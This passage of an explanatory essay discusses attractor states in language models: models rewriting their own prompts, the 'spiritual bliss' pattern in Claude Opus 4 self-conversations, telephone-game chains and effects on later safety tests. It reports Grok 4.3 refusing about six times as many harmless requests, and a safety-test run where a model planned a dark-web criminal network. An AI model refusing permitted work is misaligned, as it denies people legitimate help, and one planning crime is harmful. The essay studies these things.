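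To compare final prompts, the researchers recorded which of 14 groups of value words each one contained. The overlap between two prompts is the number of groups found in both, divided by the number found in either. If one prompt mentions honesty, curiosity and care, and another mentions honesty, curiosity and safety, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. As reported in the first section, the overlap averaged 0.587 between prompts from the same model and 0.476 between prompts from different models. Shuffling the model labels gave a same-model average of 0.493 and almost never came close to 0.587, so the models differ on this measure, but only modestly.

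GPT-5.1 had the most consistent prompts, with an overlap of 0.77, although it finished fewer than half its runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished every run but had the lowest overlap, 0.28. One of its happiness runs cut a 269-word prompt to eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Texts this short have few words to match, which lowers the overlap, but a model can evidently finish every run without arriving at the same text each time.

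### Fixed parameters and stated values

The tools let a model edit only its prompt, so its parameters stayed the same and deleting the prompt would restore the original model. The same network wrote, tested and judged every version, much as identical learners follow one another in the theory.

The outcome could be quite different if the learner changed. Suppose a single learner in the two-hypothesis example draws each signal from its own current belief, treats the signal as fresh evidence and keeps the posterior as its new prior. It begins with a probability of 0.8 for A. An "a" raises this to 0.973 and a "b" lowers it to 0.308, and the next round starts from there. The belief has no tendency to return to 0.8. The learner eventually becomes almost certain of one hypothesis, which is A in 80% of runs and B in the other 20%. The process therefore has two endpoints, and chance determines which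 one a run reaches. A model that kept training on its own output, or a system that designed its successors, would be more like this learner than like the models in the study.

The study also measured what the models wrote about their values, which may differ from how they act. Its only test of behaviour was a blind comparison for the improvement runs. The researchers took questions the models had used in their own tests and generated answers under an old prompt and its replacement. The same model then judged each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times.

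GPT-4o rewrote its description of itself a hundred times but could detect no effect on its answers, and none of 20 comparisons produced a consistent preference. For GPT-5.1, the newer prompt won 3 of 18 comparisons and the older one won 8. Even writing a first prompt beat having no prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons across five models.

A prompt can therefore list honesty in every version and have little influence on what the model does. A model may also keep behaving honestly after the word has disappeared from its prompt. To measure how much the prompts affect behavior, researchers would have to test models with different final prompts on tasks where honesty is a disadvantage. They would also need current models, since the developers of the six tested here have released newer ones, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

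### Models in conversation with themselves

The best-known example of a model settling into a pattern comes from two copies of Claude Opus 4 talking to each other without a task. Anthropic described these conversations in the model's system card, a report on its testing published in May 2025. The copies tended to turn to questions about consciousness, then to gratitude and spiritual language, and often ended with short poetic lines and strings of emoji. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained the model to behave this way.

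The pattern also appeared in automated safety tests, in which another system gave Claude Opus 4 particular tasks or roles, some of them harmful. The model still entered the state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. In one test, it began by planning a criminal network on the dark web and ended with Buddhist phrases.

One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly amplifies what the other just wrote. Suppose each reply is 10% more enthusiastic than the one before it. After 30 replies, the enthusiasm is about 17 times as strong, although no single reply looks unusual next to the previous one. If each reply is instead 10% less enthusiastic, only about 4% of the original enthusiasm remains. A small difference in habits between two models could therefore make one model's conversations with itself grow more enthusiastic and the other's less.

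Later tests found the pattern in some models from other companies too, but not in every model. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had seven models talk to copies of themselves in 60-message conversations that began with "Hello!". Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the spiritual stage within the first half and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't reach it.

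The researchers' classification of conversations could hide other endpoints. A language model assigned each stretch of conversation to one of six ordered phases, the last two of which count as spiritual bliss. A conversation that settled permanently into some other pattern would look as if it had stopped partway through the sequence.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for attractors without specifying them in advance. They had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one copy supporting a proposal and the other opposing it. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, and subtracted the average for its topic. Replies from different models started close together and then separated. When they repeated some debates with three random seeds, the conversations returned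 to similar regions. The separation also appeared when neither copy had a side to defend.

The researchers' main measure of separation is weaker evidence than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's replies, and they treat values above 1 as a sign of distinct regions. But the spread within each model's replies adds to the distance between the two sets, so the score exceeds 1 even when the regions coincide. For example, if two models each have one reply at −1 and one at +1, the average squared distance between the sets is 2 and the spread of each is 1, so the score is 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2. The repeated runs and the visible separation are better evidence that the models settle in different regions.

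Putting different models in the same debate didn't remove these differences. Across 17 pairs, the gap between two models' final replies was on average 23.6% smaller than when each had debated a copy of itself. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano closed 68% of their gap, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up very slightly further apart. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 moved about a quarter of the way towards its partners, and GPT-4.1 nano moved two thirds of the way. Partners of Claude Haiku picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself.

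### Text passed along chains of models

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) also studied chains of language models, in which each model received a text, produced a new version and passed it on. The researchers tracked how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts became. They found attractors, meaning levels toward which these properties tended to move, and the pull was stronger for toxicity than for length. The results depended on the first text, the instructions, the model and its size. Such chains could help researchers detect biases that are too small to notice in one answer but can become obvious after many retellings.

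A chain can also appear settled and then change. In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024), a story passed through 50 models, which repeated it unchanged for several generations at a time and then changed it in a burst. Ko and Geiping describe earlier work in which repeated paraphrasing ended up alternating between two versions of a text instead of settling on one. They also cite a study in which the wording of the instructions strongly influenced whether a chain narrowed to similar outputs or kept producing new ones.

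### Endpoints of values or of conversation

A bias against toxic language might count as a learned value if a model shows it in every kind of text. Spiritual bliss is harder to interpret, because a model could drift into it without preferring it.

When Anthropic showed Claude Opus 4 transcripts of the conversations, it described them as positive and said that they ought to continue. This is some evidence that the model favoured the spiritual pattern, but a model trained to be agreeable might say the same about many pleasant conversations. Its behaviour when it had a choice is better evidence. When Claude could end conversations, it ended those with itself at around the seventh turn on average, while the spiritual pattern is typical of long exchanges. If the model had been steering towards that pattern, it would presumably have kept talking.

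Conversations can also become similar in style without reaching the same opinion. Ko and Geiping asked the models for their position on the topic after every turn, on a scale from 1 to 5. When neither copy had a side to defend, each model settled at its own level, with Grok 4.1 more supportive of the proposals and Claude Haiku below the midpoint. In debates between different models, some moved towards neutrality, some GPT models adopted the side they were supposed to oppose, and Grok kept its position. Grok came to write similar replies whether it was supporting or opposing a proposal, but the positions it reported still differed.

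Agreement across developers can be just as narrow. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) prompted models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families to keep attending to their own processing. The models' descriptions of the resulting state were more alike than their descriptions in the comparison conditions. This similarity concerns how models talk about themselves under one kind of prompt, and is little evidence of which outcomes they would choose. Human writing about meditation and consciousness may also have given them the same vocabulary.

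Conversation can still affect how a model behaves afterwards. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave models surveys and safety tests with each finished conversation as context. The models then described the world as safer and better, and agreed more with moral relativism, the view that moral standards depend on one's perspective. Most of them also gave more safe answers to harmful requests, and the increase was larger after conversations that had reached spiritual bliss. Grok 4.3's increase was partly due to refusing more often in general, as it also turned down about six times as many harmless requests as before.

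The spiritual content may not have caused the difference. Conversations that reached bliss came mostly from Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, and the others mostly from Grok and GPT-4.1 nano, so the comparison is largely between models. With DeepSeek, a long conversation about arithmetic also made harmful requests less likely to succeed. The survey answers were also sensitive to context. Telling a model that it was a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes shifted many of its answers, especially on moral and social questions.

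These effects came from text that the model could still see. Its parameters did not change, so the effects would not carry over to a new conversation. On this evidence, spiritual bliss is an endpoint of some conversations, but nobody has shown that it is an endpoint of values. The effects could persist if developers used such conversations as training data. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a model to keep the state it reaches after a dialogue, in the hope of making it safer. Its next conversation with itself would start from that state, and repeating the procedure would show whether the changes died out, stabilized or kept growing.
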